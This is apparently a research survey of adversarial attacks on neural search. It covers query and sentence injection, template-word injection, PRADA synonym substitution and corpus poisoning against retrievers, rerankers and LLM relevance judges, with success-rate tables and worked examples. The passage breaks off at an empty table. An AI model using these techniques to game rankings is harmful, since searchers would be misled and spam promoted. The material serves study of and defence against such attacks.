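# Adversarially optimized documents against neural search: attacks on rerankers, dense retrievers and LLM rankers, and defences

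## How neural search ranks documents and what an attacker can change

A search engine compares a query with the documents in a collection and returns them in order of estimated relevance. For decades, search engines based this comparison on counting shared words. Neural search uses a neural ranker for some or all of this work. A neural ranker is any model that uses a trained neural network to score how relevant a document is to a query. Such models can find relevant text that shares no words with the query, and web search, code editors and chatbots that look things up now use them. However, an author can create an adversarial document by shaping its text, or an image, so that the network scores the document higher than its relevance merits.

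Research on attacks against neural search draws on two older lines of work. The first concerns web spam. Since the early web, site owners have stuffed pages with keywords and built artificial links to them, and search companies have written filters against both. The second began in computer vision, where researchers found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. In text, an attacker has to replace whole words instead of making tiny changes, and in search the goal is a better rank rather than a wrong label. In their 2025 survey of the field, *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that keyword spam poses no real threat to neural rankers because it is so easy to detect, but this holds only where a search system runs a spam filter.

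Most of the experiments use three test collections. MS MARCO has 8,841,823 short web passages and real search queries, usually with a single passage marked relevant for each query. The TREC Deep Learning track, a yearly evaluation that began in 2019, used the same passages, and its assessors graded many of them for a few dozen queries. The *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) describes a grading scale from "nothing to do with the query" to "contains the exact answer". *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) combines 18 datasets from nine kinds of search task, with between 3,600 and 15 million documents each, to test how models perform on material unlike their training data.

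### One query through the pipeline

Suppose someone searches the MS MARCO passages for "is cooked rice safe to reheat". Running a large network on all 8.8 million passages for every query would take far too much computation, so a fast first stage picks perhaps 100 candidates and a slower model puts them in order. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), for instance, uses BM25 to pick 100 candidates, and all later stages rerank them.

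BM25 is the standard keyword-matching score. For a query $q$ and a document $d$ it is

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N}{df_t}\cdot\frac{tf_{t,d}}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{avdl}\right)+tf_{t,d}}$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ of the query. $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $df_t$ is the number that contain $t$, so the logarithm is large for a rare word like "reheat" and close to zero for a common one like "is". $tf_{t,d}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length, and $avdl$ is the average document length. The constant $b$, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the formula penalizes long documents, and $k_1$ sets how much repetition counts. At $k_1=0$ only the presence of the word matters, while a very large value amounts to using the raw count. The textbook page *Okapi BM25* recommends a $k_1$ between 1.2 and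 2. Thakur and colleagues used $k_1=0.9$ and $b=0.4$.

The second fraction can never exceed 1. With $k_1=0.9$ and a document of average length, one occurrence of "reheat" gives 0.53 of the word's maximum score, two give 0.69 and ten give 0.92, so a spammer gains less from each repetition. BM25 also doesn't account for meaning. A passage warning that leftovers of this grain cause food poisoning when warmed up again might answer the question perfectly but score almost nothing because its wording differs from the query's.

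Dense retrievers exist to close that gap. A dense retriever runs the query and each document separately through the same kind of encoder, which turns each into an embedding, a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Relevance is then the dot product of the two vectors, or their cosine similarity:

$$s(q,d)=e_q\cdot e_d \qquad\text{or}\qquad s(q,d)=\frac{e_q\cdot e_d}{\lVert e_q\rVert\,\lVert e_d\rVert}$$

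The cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors, while the dot product also grows with their length. Because a document's vector does not depend on the query, the operator can compute all 8.8 million in advance. At search time, the system encodes only the short query and looks up its nearest neighbours. This helps an attacker, because a planted passage has the same vector for every query, and if that vector is close to those of many queries, the passage can rank highly for all of them.

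Current dense retrievers beat BM25 by a wide margin on most collections. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) reports nDCG@10, which scores how well a system orders its top ten results from 0 to 1. On the TREC 2019 queries, BM25 scored 0.50 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model scored 0.76. BM25 still did better on Touché-2020, a BEIR dataset of arguments on debatable questions, by 0.44 to 0.36.

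The second stage usually belongs to a cross-encoder reranker, which reads query and document together and outputs one relevance score. In the 2024 preprint of their survey Liu and colleagues write any ranker as

$$f(q,d)=g\big(\psi(q),\,\phi(d),\,\eta(q,d)\big)$$

where $\psi$ and $\phi$ extract features from the query and the document alone, $\eta$ extracts features from the pair, and $g$ combines them into a score. A dense retriever typically has no $\eta$. In a cross-encoder the pair is the whole input, so the network can connect "reheat" in the query with "warmed up again" in the passage. The price is one pass through the network per candidate, with nothing computed in advance.

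The newest option is an LLM reranker, a large language model prompted to compare or order the candidates. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Podolak, Perić and colleagues (2025) describe four ways to prompt it.

| Method | What one prompt contains | What the model outputs | Model calls for n candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointwise | The query and one document | "Yes" or "no", with probabilities that serve as the score | n |
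| Pairwise | The query and two documents | The more relevant of the two | About n²/2, fewer with a sorting algorithm |
| Listwise | The query and a window of numbered documents | The numbers in order of relevance | r·n/s, for r passes with a window that moves s places at a time |
| Setwise | The query and a small set of c documents | The most relevant one | On the order of n + k·log(n), logarithm to base c, to find the top k by heapsort |

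For 100 candidates, comparing every pair takes 4,950 calls, so people use sorting algorithms to make fewer comparisons. Pointwise prompting needs the model's token probabilities, so it does not work with closed models that hide them. The methods also differ in what an adversarial document can affect. In a pointwise prompt, the document appears with the query and no other candidates. In the other three methods, it shares the prompt with its competitors, so any of its text can also affect how the model ranks them.

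These rerankers work well but slowly. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) reranked 100 BM25 candidates with nine open models on the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries. BM25 alone had an nDCG@10 of 0.493. The best combination, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model choosing among three passages at a time, reached 0.733. Averaged over the nine models, that method took about 448 comparisons and 88 seconds per query. Their own variant puts all the remaining candidates into each prompt and asks for the best and the worst, so it orders the full list in 50 comparisons. An attacker's text therefore stays in every prompt until the model picks it as the best or worst.

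Reranking does not always improve results. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), an LLM reranker raised a strong dense retriever's score from 22.3 to 35.1 (nDCG@10 times 100) on BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that require reasoning. On BEIR, the dense retriever alone scored 63.1, while the best reranked system scored 60.3. An operator with BEIR-like traffic could sensibly skip reranking, and an attacker would then have to fool only the retriever.

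In a two-stage system, the reranker can rank only the documents that the first stage retrieved, a limit that *Reproducing Adaptive Reranking for Reasoning-Intensive IR* (2026) calls "bounded recall". The first-stage ranking can also affect the final order. Podolak and colleagues, for example, instruct the model to keep the candidate with the better earlier rank whenever it is unsure.

### What the attacker controls

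Suppose a shop that sells rice cookers wants its product page shown to people who ask about reheating rice, even though the page doesn't answer their questions. The shop can edit the page or publish new ones, but it can't change the ranker's weights or training.

For the edited page, Liu and colleagues state the attacker's goal as

$$\max_{p}\;\Big(K-\pi_f(q,\,d\oplus p)+\lambda\cdot \mathrm{Sim}(d,\,d\oplus p)\Big)$$

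Here $d\oplus p$ is the document after the change $p$, and $\pi_f$ is its rank for query $q$ under ranker $f$. Rank 1 is the best, so the first part grows as the document moves up the ranking. $K$ is the number of top results that matter. Sim measures how similar the edited document is to the original, and $\lambda$ sets how much ranking gain the attacker will give up for that similarity.

Adding documents to a searchable collection without changing the model is corpus poisoning. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, formalize it as

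$$\max_{|P_{adv}|\le B}\;\Pr_{q\sim D}\Big[P_{adv}\cap \text{Top-}k\big(q\mid P\cup P_{adv}\big)\neq\emptyset\Big]$$

The attacker adds a set $P_{adv}$ of at most $B$ passages to the corpus $P$, and wants at least one of them to rank in the top $k$ for as many queries as possible from a target distribution $D$. Rank is hard to optimize directly because it changes in discrete steps and words come from a fixed vocabulary. In practice, attackers instead try to raise the score the ranker gives their text, often using the model's gradients to choose which words to try.

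Published attacks make very different assumptions about the attacker's resources, and access to the model matters a great deal. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients. This can be a realistic assumption because open models are widely used. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that MiniLM-L6, an openly available retriever, had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025, and that some search products ship with open models. A black-box attacker lacks this access and typically sends the target many queries, collects the ranked lists and trains a surrogate model on them. The attacker then optimizes a document against the surrogate and hopes that it also works against the target.

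Attackers also differ in how much they know about the queries. In the easiest setting, the attacker knows the exact wording people will type. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider it more realistic that an attacker knows only the topic. They test this case by building the attack from half of the MS MARCO queries about a concept, such as Harry Potter, and measuring its success on the other half. In their hardest setting, the attacker wants to appear in results for all kinds of searches and has only a sample of general queries to learn from.

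Attacks range from editing one page to adding a great many new ones, so a success rate means little without the number of documents involved. Ten passages are about 0.0001% of the MS MARCO collection. Liu and colleagues report that studies generally keep the injected documents below 10% of the original number, which would allow about 880,000 in MS MARCO.

Optimized passages are often gibberish, which a person spots at once and a program can flag by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Some researchers therefore require fluent wording and check it with perplexity scores, grammar checkers, spam detectors and human raters. The Sim term above serves the same purpose for an edited page, but a newly written passage has no original to resemble. Ben-Tov and Sharif instead require each passage to open with the attacker's message, word for word, and let the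 optimizer change only what follows, because a top-ranked passage that lacks the message is useless to the attacker.

### Counting success

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed, but authors define success differently. In the survey, ASR is the percentage of target documents that the attack moves up the ranking for their target query. Taken literally, this counts a move from 90th to 89th place as a success. Many studies therefore also report the average number of places gained or the share of documents that reach the top ten.

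Appeared@k is the share of queries with at least one adversarial document in the top $k$. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues report it with $k=20$ as ASR@20, so a reader cannot identify a paper's measure from its label alone.

The damage to everyone else's results is a third quantity. To get nDCG@10, one adds up the relevance grades of the top ten results, each divided by a discount that grows with its position, and divides by the same sum for the ideal order:

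$$\mathrm{nDCG@10}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} rel_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{10} rel_i^{*}/\log_2(i+1)}$$

The loss is the score on the clean collection minus the score after the attack. It can differ sharply from appeared@k. If an MS MARCO query's only relevant passage ranks first and an adversarial passage lands above it, nDCG@10 drops from 1 to 0.63. If the adversarial passage lands just below it, the loss is zero, even though the searcher now sees the attacker's text in second place and appeared@10 records a hit.

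There is a more serious mismatch between studies of first-stage retrieval and studies of reranking, so an 80% success rate in one cannot be compared with 80% in the other. Appeared@10 over the whole of MS MARCO measures how often a planted passage reaches the top ten in a collection of 8.8 million. A reranking study normally edits one of the 100 candidates that the first stage retrieved for a query and measures how far it rises. A document placed at random would make the top ten of such a list one time in ten, but would make the top ten of the full collection only about one time in 880,000. The denominators also differ, since appeared@k is calculated over queries and the attacker can use several documents against each one, whereas promotion within a list is normally calculated over single documents, each attacking a single query.

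According to the *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021), the separate reranking task gives every participant the same 100 documents so that teams can work on estimating relevance without building a whole search system. An attack study that uses a fixed list like this assumes that the adversarial document has already passed the first stage and would pass again after the edit. Swapping "reheat" for a synonym might raise the page's cross-encoder score but remove the keyword match that put it among BM25's 100 candidates.

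## Pasting the query or unrelated text into a document

In the simplest attacks on neural search, the attacker just copies and pastes text into a document, without gradients, a surrogate model or optimization. This makes them a useful baseline for more elaborate attacks. Query injection adds the query or its key words to a document that doesn't answer the query, so that the document looks relevant. Sentence injection puts the attacker's own text into a document that does answer the query, and searchers see that text because the rest of the document ranks well.

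Take the shop that wants its advertisement shown to people who ask "is cooked rice safe to reheat". It could build any of these passages:

| Variant | Resulting passage |
| --- | --- |
| Query injection | Is cooked rice safe to reheat? Our cookers come with a two-year warranty and free delivery. |
| Keyword injection | Cooked rice safe reheat. Our cookers come with a two-year warranty and free delivery. |
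| Query injection into scrambled words | Is cooked rice safe to reheat? Delivery seldom copper our the river warranty. |
| Sentence injection at the start | Our cookers come with a two-year warranty and free delivery. Cooked rice is safe to reheat if you chilled it within an hour and heat it until it steams. |
| Sentence injection at the end | Cooked rice is safe to reheat if you chilled it within an hour and heat it until it steams. Our cookers come with a two-year warranty and free delivery. |

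The scrambled passage carries no message, so a shop would have no use for it. Researchers include it because it can't be relevant, so any high score is clearly a mistake by the model.

In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested all of these variants on the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries against five dense retrievers, four rerankers that score one document at a time, and two LLM judges. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade relevance on the same 0-to-3 scale as TREC's human assessors, and researchers use its grades to evaluate search systems. For query injection, they drew five random MS MARCO passages and five sets of scrambled words per query. For sentence injection, they inserted five random sentences per query into a relevant passage. The attacker adds only one altered passage at a time.

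The first figure in each cell below is the percentage of attempts in which the altered passage ranked first, and the second is the percentage in which it ranked in the top five. For the two judges, the figures are the percentage of passages that scored 3 and the percentage that scored at least 2. Every pasted query is at the start of the passage.

| Model | Query once, random passage | Query three times, random passage | Query three times, scrambled words | Sentence at start of relevant passage | Sentence at end of relevant passage |
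| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Retrievers* | | | | | |
| BGE-base | 0.4 / 1.6 | 17.5 / 42.9 | 43.5 / 74.6 | 2.5 / 34.2 | 6.8 / 59.6 |
| BGE-large | 0.0 / 1.4 | 12.0 / 34.0 | 38.6 / 73.4 | 8.7 / 56.3 | 10.7 / 76.3 |
| E5, supervised | 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.4 / 46.8 | 22.7 / 53.4 | 9.9 / 66.4 | 23.1 / 83.7 |
| E5, unsupervised | 6.8 / 18.4 | 14.6 / 37.5 | 47.8 / 72.2 | 3.5 / 33.2 | 15.9 / 53.8 |
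| Arctic-base | 0.6 / 4.3 | 16.3 / 42.5 | 30.5 / 63.3 | 8.9 / 56.1 | 14.0 / 83.9 |
| *Rerankers* | | | | | |
| MiniLM | 13.0 / 36.9 | 24.7 / 50.9 | 20.2 / 48.0 | 0.4 / 62.5 | 6.8 / 92.6 |
| monoT5-base | 7.6 / 26.6 | 29.3 / 61.2 | 32.8 / 65.6 | 0.4 / 57.3 | 16.7 / 96.9 |
| monoT5-large | 4.5 / 25.6 | 27.2 / 57.1 | 39.0 / 72.8 | 0.0 / 42.1 | 1.4 / 88.0 |
| RankT5-base | 1.9 / 8.5 | 15.7 / 42.5 | 23.3 / 51.8 | 7.2 / 74.4 | 14.2 / 97.3 |
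| *LLM judges* | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 53.2 / 97.9 | 30.6 / 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 0.6 / 1.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 22.6 / 59.5 | 17.6 / 59.8 |

The retriever and reranker rows are not comparable because the retrievers search all of MS MARCO and the rerankers only reorder BM25's top 100. None of these models is newer than 2024.

### What pasted queries achieve

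Pasting the query once into a random passage has little effect on most of the retrievers. BGE-base ranked the passage first in 0.4% of attempts, and BGE-large never did. Pasting three copies raised the rate to 17.5% for BGE-base, and from 7.6% to 29.3% for monoT5-base. Unlike BM25, these models have no term that dampens repetition. Keywords alone are less effective than the full query. Three copies of the keywords at the start of a random passage put it first in 6.6% of attempts with BGE-base and 19.8% with monoT5-base.

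Pasting the query into scrambled words usually works better than pasting it into a real passage. Tamber and Lin aren't sure why, but suggest that the query has more influence on the score when there is no coherent context around it. The query is generally most effective at the start of the passage. MonoT5-base ranked a random passage first in 7.6% of attempts when one copy of the query was at the start, 3.7% when it was in the middle and none when it was at the end. Unsupervised E5 was an exception with random passages, where it was more vulnerable to a query at the end than at the start (22.1% against 6.8%), but with scrambled words it was more vulnerable at the start.

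These averages understate how well query injection would work for many real attackers, who rarely start from a random page. Tamber and Lin also pasted the query once at the start of passages that already ranked fifth. This moved the passage to first place 54.6% of the time with BGE-large and 71.1% with monoT5-large. The rice-cooker shop's page is at least about rice, so it probably falls between the two cases.

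The choice of test queries matters just as much. On CLIMATE-FEVER, a BEIR dataset whose queries are claims about climate change, pasting the query once into a random passage made monoT5-large rank that passage first in 98.9% of attempts, compared with 4.5% on the TREC queries. On SciFact, whose queries are scientific claims, the success rate was 85.2%. Tamber and Lin think the claim format may be responsible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also succeeded 74.6% of the time on FiQA, whose queries are finance questions. Collection size doesn't explain the high rates either, since CLIMATE-FEVER has 5.4 million passages and FiQA has fewer than 58,000.

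### What an unrelated sentence costs

For sentence injection, Tamber and Lin took the passage that each model already scored highest for the query and inserted a random MS MARCO sentence. The attacker adds this altered copy to the collection alongside the original, so to rank first it must outscore the same text without the inserted sentence. Supervised E5 ranked the altered copy first in 23.1% of attempts when the sentence came at the end.

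The top-five figures would matter more to an attacker, since ranking second, directly below the clean original, is still very good. monoT5-base kept the altered passage in its top five 96.9% of the time when the unrelated sentence was at the end, but only 57.3% when it was at the start. Adding a second unrelated sentence lowered BGE-base's top-five figure from 34.2% to 16.1%. Retrievers and rerankers do penalize irrelevant material, but the altered passage can still rank in the top five.

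GPT-4o almost never gave a high grade to a random passage with a pasted query, but it graded 97.9% of relevant passages with an unrelated sentence at the start as highly or perfectly relevant. The grading scale allows a 2 for an answer "hidden amongst extraneous information", which fairly describes these passages, so the clearer error is that 53.2% got a 3, a grade reserved for passages "dedicated to the query". GPT-4o gave fewer 3s when the unrelated sentence came last (30.6%) and slightly more with two unrelated sentences (55.7%), the opposite of what a judge that penalized irrelevant text would do.

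An attacker can also generate a passage instead of copying a top-ranked one. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write a relevant passage of about 100 words for each query, then put an unrelated sentence at the start. BGE-base ranked these passages first in 24.1% of attempts, up from 2.5% with passages from the collection. For monoT5-base, the rate rose from 0.4% to 35.5%. Tamber and Lin suggest that generated text does better because it is coherent and complete. But part of the increase is probably because a generated passage doesn't have to outrank an unmodified copy of itself in the collection. This should affect the top-five rates less, and they rose by a smaller factor, from 34.2% to 55.7% for BGE-base and from 57.3% to 74.4% for monoT5-base.

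The content of the inserted sentence makes little difference to the retrievers and rerankers. Tamber and Lin compared random sentences with potentially hateful ones of similar length from the ToxiGen dataset. BGE-large kept 79.4% of the passages with a hateful sentence in its top five, compared with 70.1% of those with a random one. GPT-4o gave a score of 3 to 41.4% of the passages with a hateful sentence, compared with 63.1% of those with a random one, but it still gave at least a 2 to 96.0% of the passages with a hateful sentence. Larger models are not reliably more robust, since BGE-large was more vulnerable to inserted sentences than BGE-base.

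### LLM judges and query words

Some LLM judges lack GPT-4o's resistance to pasted queries. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models with human assessors on 4,222 passages from the TREC 2021 and 2022 tracks. The humans judged 33% of the passages relevant. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 labelled 53% relevant and Command-R+ labelled 84% relevant. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly labelled relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it rightly rejected.

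That is only a correlation, so they ran an experiment. For each of the 53 queries from 2021, they generated a passage of 100 random words and inserted the query once at a random position. GPT-4 with the basic prompt graded about 26% of these passages as perfectly relevant. Two longer prompts, one asking for an explanation and one asking how useful the passage would be for a report, reduced the error. Scattering the query's words through the passage also misled GPT-4 less often than inserting the whole query.

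Real passages that both the humans and the model had judged irrelevant caused more errors than nonsense did, but the errors were smaller. GPT-4 mostly raised these passages from 0 to 1, the grade for text that seems related to the query but doesn't answer it. GPT-4o made few errors on the nonsense passages, and Tamber and Lin found similar results using the same basic prompt. Llama-3.1 was less consistent in their tests, giving 22.3% of the passages at least a 2 when they put keywords at the end of scrambled words.

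Agreement with human assessors only partly predicts this weakness. Across combinations of model and prompt, Alaofi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.68 between agreement and the size of the keyword errors. Judges with higher agreement tended to make smaller errors, but some still failed badly. Developers can train rankers on such labels, which could teach the rankers to reward query words too.

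### Words from the reranker's own prompt

Query injection targets particular queries. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, looked for words that would raise a document's score for any query. They mainly attacked monoT5, which takes the query and the document in a fixed template, with a label before each and a final label where the model's relevance judgment goes. The score is the probability that the model's next word is "true". Anyone who knows the template can put its words into a document.

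They reranked BM25's top 1,000 candidates and tried each word at the start, at the end and at random positions, repeating it one to five times. Putting the closing label at the start five times worked best on monoT5-base. On the TREC 2019 queries, it moved passages up by an average of 63.6 places, and 78% of passages rose. The same word moved passages up about 15 places with monoT5-large and down about four with the 3-billion-parameter version, even in its best setting.

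The results don't support the idea that the model treats the planted words as a relevance judgement someone has already made. On monoT5-base, adding the negative answer after the label gained 47.4 places, while adding the positive answer gained 31.1. An ordinary noun from outside the template, which Parry and colleagues included as a control, gained 57.4 places on monoT5-base and 111.7 on monoT5-small. Some of the effect may come from the label-like format or from quirks of individual words, but the experiments don't show which.

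An average gain of 64 places is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the list had 1,000 candidates and passages that already ranked high moved much less than those in the middle. In a worst-case test where every non-relevant document used the edit that helped it most, monoT5's nDCG@10 on TREC 2019 fell from 0.70 to 0.67. The attack also transfers poorly to other rankers. The closing label gained only 6.9 places with Electra, a cross-encoder that doesn't use a template, although a synonym of it gained 30. The attack didn't help against BM25, since words that don't match the query only make the document longer.

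### Why surface features outweigh the answer

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, offer the best explanation of why pasted text works on dense retrievers. They built pairs of documents that differed in only one respect, using Re-DocRED, a dataset that marks which sentences of Wikipedia articles state which facts. Each fact links one entity to another, such as a video game to its publisher. A template turns the fact into a question about the first entity, with the second entity as the answer. Knowing which sentence contains the answer, the researchers could move it, remove it or surround it with other text.

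Each test used 250 questions. For question $q_i$, they computed the difference in retrieval score between the two documents, $d_i=M(q_i,D_1)-M(q_i,D_2)$, and then a paired t-statistic:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{SE(d)}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference and $SE(d)$ is its standard error. A value above about 1.97 means the model scores $D_1$ higher so consistently that chance is an unlikely explanation.

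The tests showed four preferences:

- **Short documents.** The answer sentence alone scored higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of the article.
- **Early position.** The answer sentence scored highest at the start of the document, and every model gave it less credit further in.
- **Repeated entities.** Documents scored higher when their other sentences also named the entity in the question.
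- **Literal matches.** Documents scored higher when they used the same form of a name as the question, for instance "US" for "US" instead of "United States". With short names in the questions, t was 14.4 for Contriever trained on MS MARCO and 16.6 for Dragon+.

With 250 pairs, those last two values correspond to average differences of about 0.9 and 1.05 standard deviations, so the effect is large as well as consistent. Containing the answer also raised a document's score in most models, but often less reliably than these surface features did. Unsupervised Contriever scored documents slightly higher when they lacked the answer.

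Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the preference for short documents to the way a dense retriever squeezes a whole text into one vector. A toy version shows how this would help an attacker. Suppose a document's embedding is simply the average of its word vectors, and a share $\alpha$ of the words comes from on-topic text with average vector $u$, while the rest has average vector $v$. Then

$$e_q\cdot e_d=\alpha\,(e_q\cdot u)+(1-\alpha)\,(e_q\cdot v)$$

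An average MS MARCO passage has 58 words, and the reheating query has six. Pasting the query once into an unrelated passage makes $\alpha$ 6/64, or 9%, and pasting it three times makes it 18/76, or 24%. If the shop adds its ten-word advertisement to a relevant passage, 58 of the 68 words, or 85%, are still on topic. This would explain why repetition helps query injection so much and why one unrelated sentence does so little damage.

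Real encoders mix information between words before pooling, and many use the vector of a single special token instead of an average. An average also ignores word order, so it can't explain the preference for early text. Earlier work that Fayyaz and colleagues cite found that this preference appears during pretraining and grows with fine-tuning on MS MARCO. Training could also explain why monoT5, a cross-encoder that produces no document vector, responds to position in much the same way.

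These preferences have a larger effect when combined. In their final test, Fayyaz and colleagues paired a short decoy with a document that contained the answer. For a question about who published a video game, the decoy gave the game's title twice and then mentioned its mixed reviews. The other document named the publisher, but in a sentence between two copies of a description of a Nigerian town. All eight models nearly always scored the decoy higher. Contriever scored the document with the answer higher in 0.4% of pairs, Dragon+ in 1.2% and the much larger ReasonIR-8B in 8.0%.

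Those figures are a worst case, because the researchers designed the test so that every preference worked against the right document, and few real pages contain one useful sentence among eight irrelevant ones. But the same weaknesses also appear in ordinary searches. Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 naturally occurring retrieval failures and found an overlong document in 33, a missing answer in 19 and a literal-match problem in 11.

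## Changing a few words to fool a reranker

Pasted queries are easy to spot. If a shop opens its product page with "Is cooked rice safe to reheat?" three times in a row, readers will notice and so will a basic spam filter. In a word substitution ranking attack, the attacker instead replaces a few of the document's words with synonyms, hoping that the ranker will prefer the new version and that readers won't see anything odd. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, defined the task as finding an edited document $d^{adv}$ such that

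$$\mathrm{Rank}_L(q,d^{adv})<\mathrm{Rank}_L(q,d)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Sim}(d,d^{adv})\ge\epsilon$$

Here $L$ is the ranked list for query $q$ and $\epsilon$ is the minimum similarity between the edited document and the original. Wu and colleagues also give the attacker a budget of 50 word pieces for a long web document and 20 for a short passage. Any rise in rank satisfies the definition.

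### Choosing and replacing the words

PRADA is designed for an attacker who can see the target's rankings but not its scores or gradients. It takes its gradients from a surrogate model $f_s$, trained on the target's ranked lists, and uses the target itself only to check whether an edit worked. The attack has five steps:

1. Measure how far the document is from the top of the list, with the loss $\mathcal{L}=\sum_{d'}\max\big(0,\ \beta-f_s(q,d)+f_s(q,d')\big)$. The sum runs over the competing documents $d'$. A competitor adds nothing to the loss once the attacker's document outscores it by the margin $\beta$, usually 1.
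2. Compute the importance of each word piece $t$, $I(t)=\lVert\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial e_t\rVert_2^2$, where $e_t$ is its input vector. A large value means that a small change to that vector would change the loss a lot. Only the most important pieces go on to the next step.
3. Move the vectors of those pieces in the direction that lowers the loss. The shifted vectors would rank better but don't correspond to real words.
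4. Look up synonyms for each word in a set of counter-fitted word vectors, which researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Candidates need a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word.
5. Substitute greedily. Starting with the most important word, insert the synonym closest to the shifted vector and ask the target for the new ranking. Keep the edit if the document rose, and undo it otherwise.

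PRADA works through its whole word list, but an attacker who only wanted a top-ten place could stop on reaching it.

The scores in this example are invented and, for simplicity, are the same for the surrogate and the target. The shop's page reads "Keep boiled rice in the fridge and warm it within a day. Our cookers have a secure lid." It scores 2.0 for the reheating query, while five competitors score 4.0, 3.1, 2.6, 2.2 and 1.4, so it ranks fifth of six. With $\beta=1$, the loss is 3.0 + 2.1 + 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 8.3.

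| Word | Importance (invented) | Synonym tried | New score (invented) | New rank | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| boiled | 0.9 | cooked | 2.4 | 4 | Keep |
| secure | 0.7 | safe | 2.7 | 3 | Keep |
| warm | 0.5 | lukewarm | 2.5 | 4 | Undo |
| lid | 0.2 | cover | 2.8 | 3 | Undo |

The page ends up third, with two of its 18 words changed and a loss of 5.1. The last edit raised the score, but the attacker sees only ranks and the page didn't move up, so the attacker discards that edit. Both successful edits also happened to add a query word to the page, but "safe" now describes a lid and gives the searcher no information about rice.

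### The first attacks, 2020 to 2022

The earliest demonstration, *One word at a time* (Raval and Verma, 2020), changed one to five words in relevant documents to lower their rank rather than raise it. It attacked DRMM, Duet and KNRM, three neural rankers that predate the use of BERT, the language model behind most later cross-encoders. The attack used differential evolution, which needs the ranker's scores but no gradients. This search starts with random edits, combines them into new ones and keeps whichever lower the document's score the most. With 500 candidates and 100 rounds, it scored roughly 50,000 versions of each document.

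Changing one word was enough to push every relevant document down at least one place, but this is a weak test because replacing a random word with its nearest neighbour did the same to 50–67% of documents. Drops of five or more places distinguish the attack from random edits much better. On MS MARCO, the one-word attack caused such drops for 89% of documents with KNRM, 87% with Duet and only 11% with DRMM, while the random edit almost never did. The results are now of historical interest because these rankers are obsolete and an attacker can rarely edit a competitor's page.

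Wu and colleagues instead tried to raise documents' ranks in a fine-tuned BERT reranker, using a method called PRADA. For each of 200 queries, they attacked nine documents, one from each band of ten between ranks 11 and 100. PRADA raised 96.7% of web documents by changing 4.0% of their words, and 91.4% of passages by changing 7.8%. Other methods in the same test replaced 50 words per document, or about 13%, so PRADA's 4.0% is about 15 words.

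These success rates are less impressive next to the baselines. Overwriting part of the text with repeated query words raised the rank of 93.1% of the documents and 99.5% of the passages. Even replacing the first 50 words with random ones raised 65.9% of the documents, but only 9.3% of the passages. Because any rise in rank counts as a success, many edits that no attacker would want are counted too.

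Wu and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On web documents, shifting the vectors in random directions instead of along the gradient lowered the success rate only from 96.7% to 94.7%. Choosing words at random lowered it to 86.1%, and dropping both the synonym lists and the check against the target's ranking lowered it to 39.6%. PRADA's success therefore seems to come mostly from trying plausible words and checking the target's ranking to see whether they helped, up to 50 times per document.

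PRADA did much worse in a later test on a different target. In *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) ran it against a MiniLM cross-encoder that reranked 1,000 candidates for each of 1,000 queries. PRADA raised 77.9% of the passages that started between ranks 51 and 100, by an average of 23 places, but brought only 3.5% into the top ten. Pasting the query at the start of the passage brought 86.9% into the top ten. PRADA moved 0.02% of the passages at the very bottom of the list into the top ten. Chen and colleagues note that PRADA works better against weaker rankers, which may explain part of the gap with the original results.

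### A single query-related word

Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, cut the edit to one word. They choose it by averaging the vectors of the query's words and finding the vocabulary word closest to that average:

$$v(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}v(q_i),\qquad q_{center}=\arg\max_{w}\ \cos\big(v(w),v(q)\big)$$

They call this word the query center. The search covers the whole vocabulary of the counter-fitted vectors, so the query center does not have to be a word from the query, but it will be close to the query in meaning.

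Karmakar and colleagues tested three ways of getting the word into a document. The first inserts it at the very start. The second replaces the document word most similar to it. The third is a white-box attack that picks the 20 positions with the largest gradients, tries the word at each and keeps the version with the highest score. The targets were a BERT reranker and monoT5, each reordering BM25's top 100 passages for the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries. They also ran PRADA with direct access to the target's gradients, so that it had the same access as the white-box attack. The first figure in the table is the percentage of attempts that raised the document's rank at all, and the second is the average number of places gained.

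| Attack | BERT, 2019 | BERT, 2020 | monoT5, 2019 | monoT5, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
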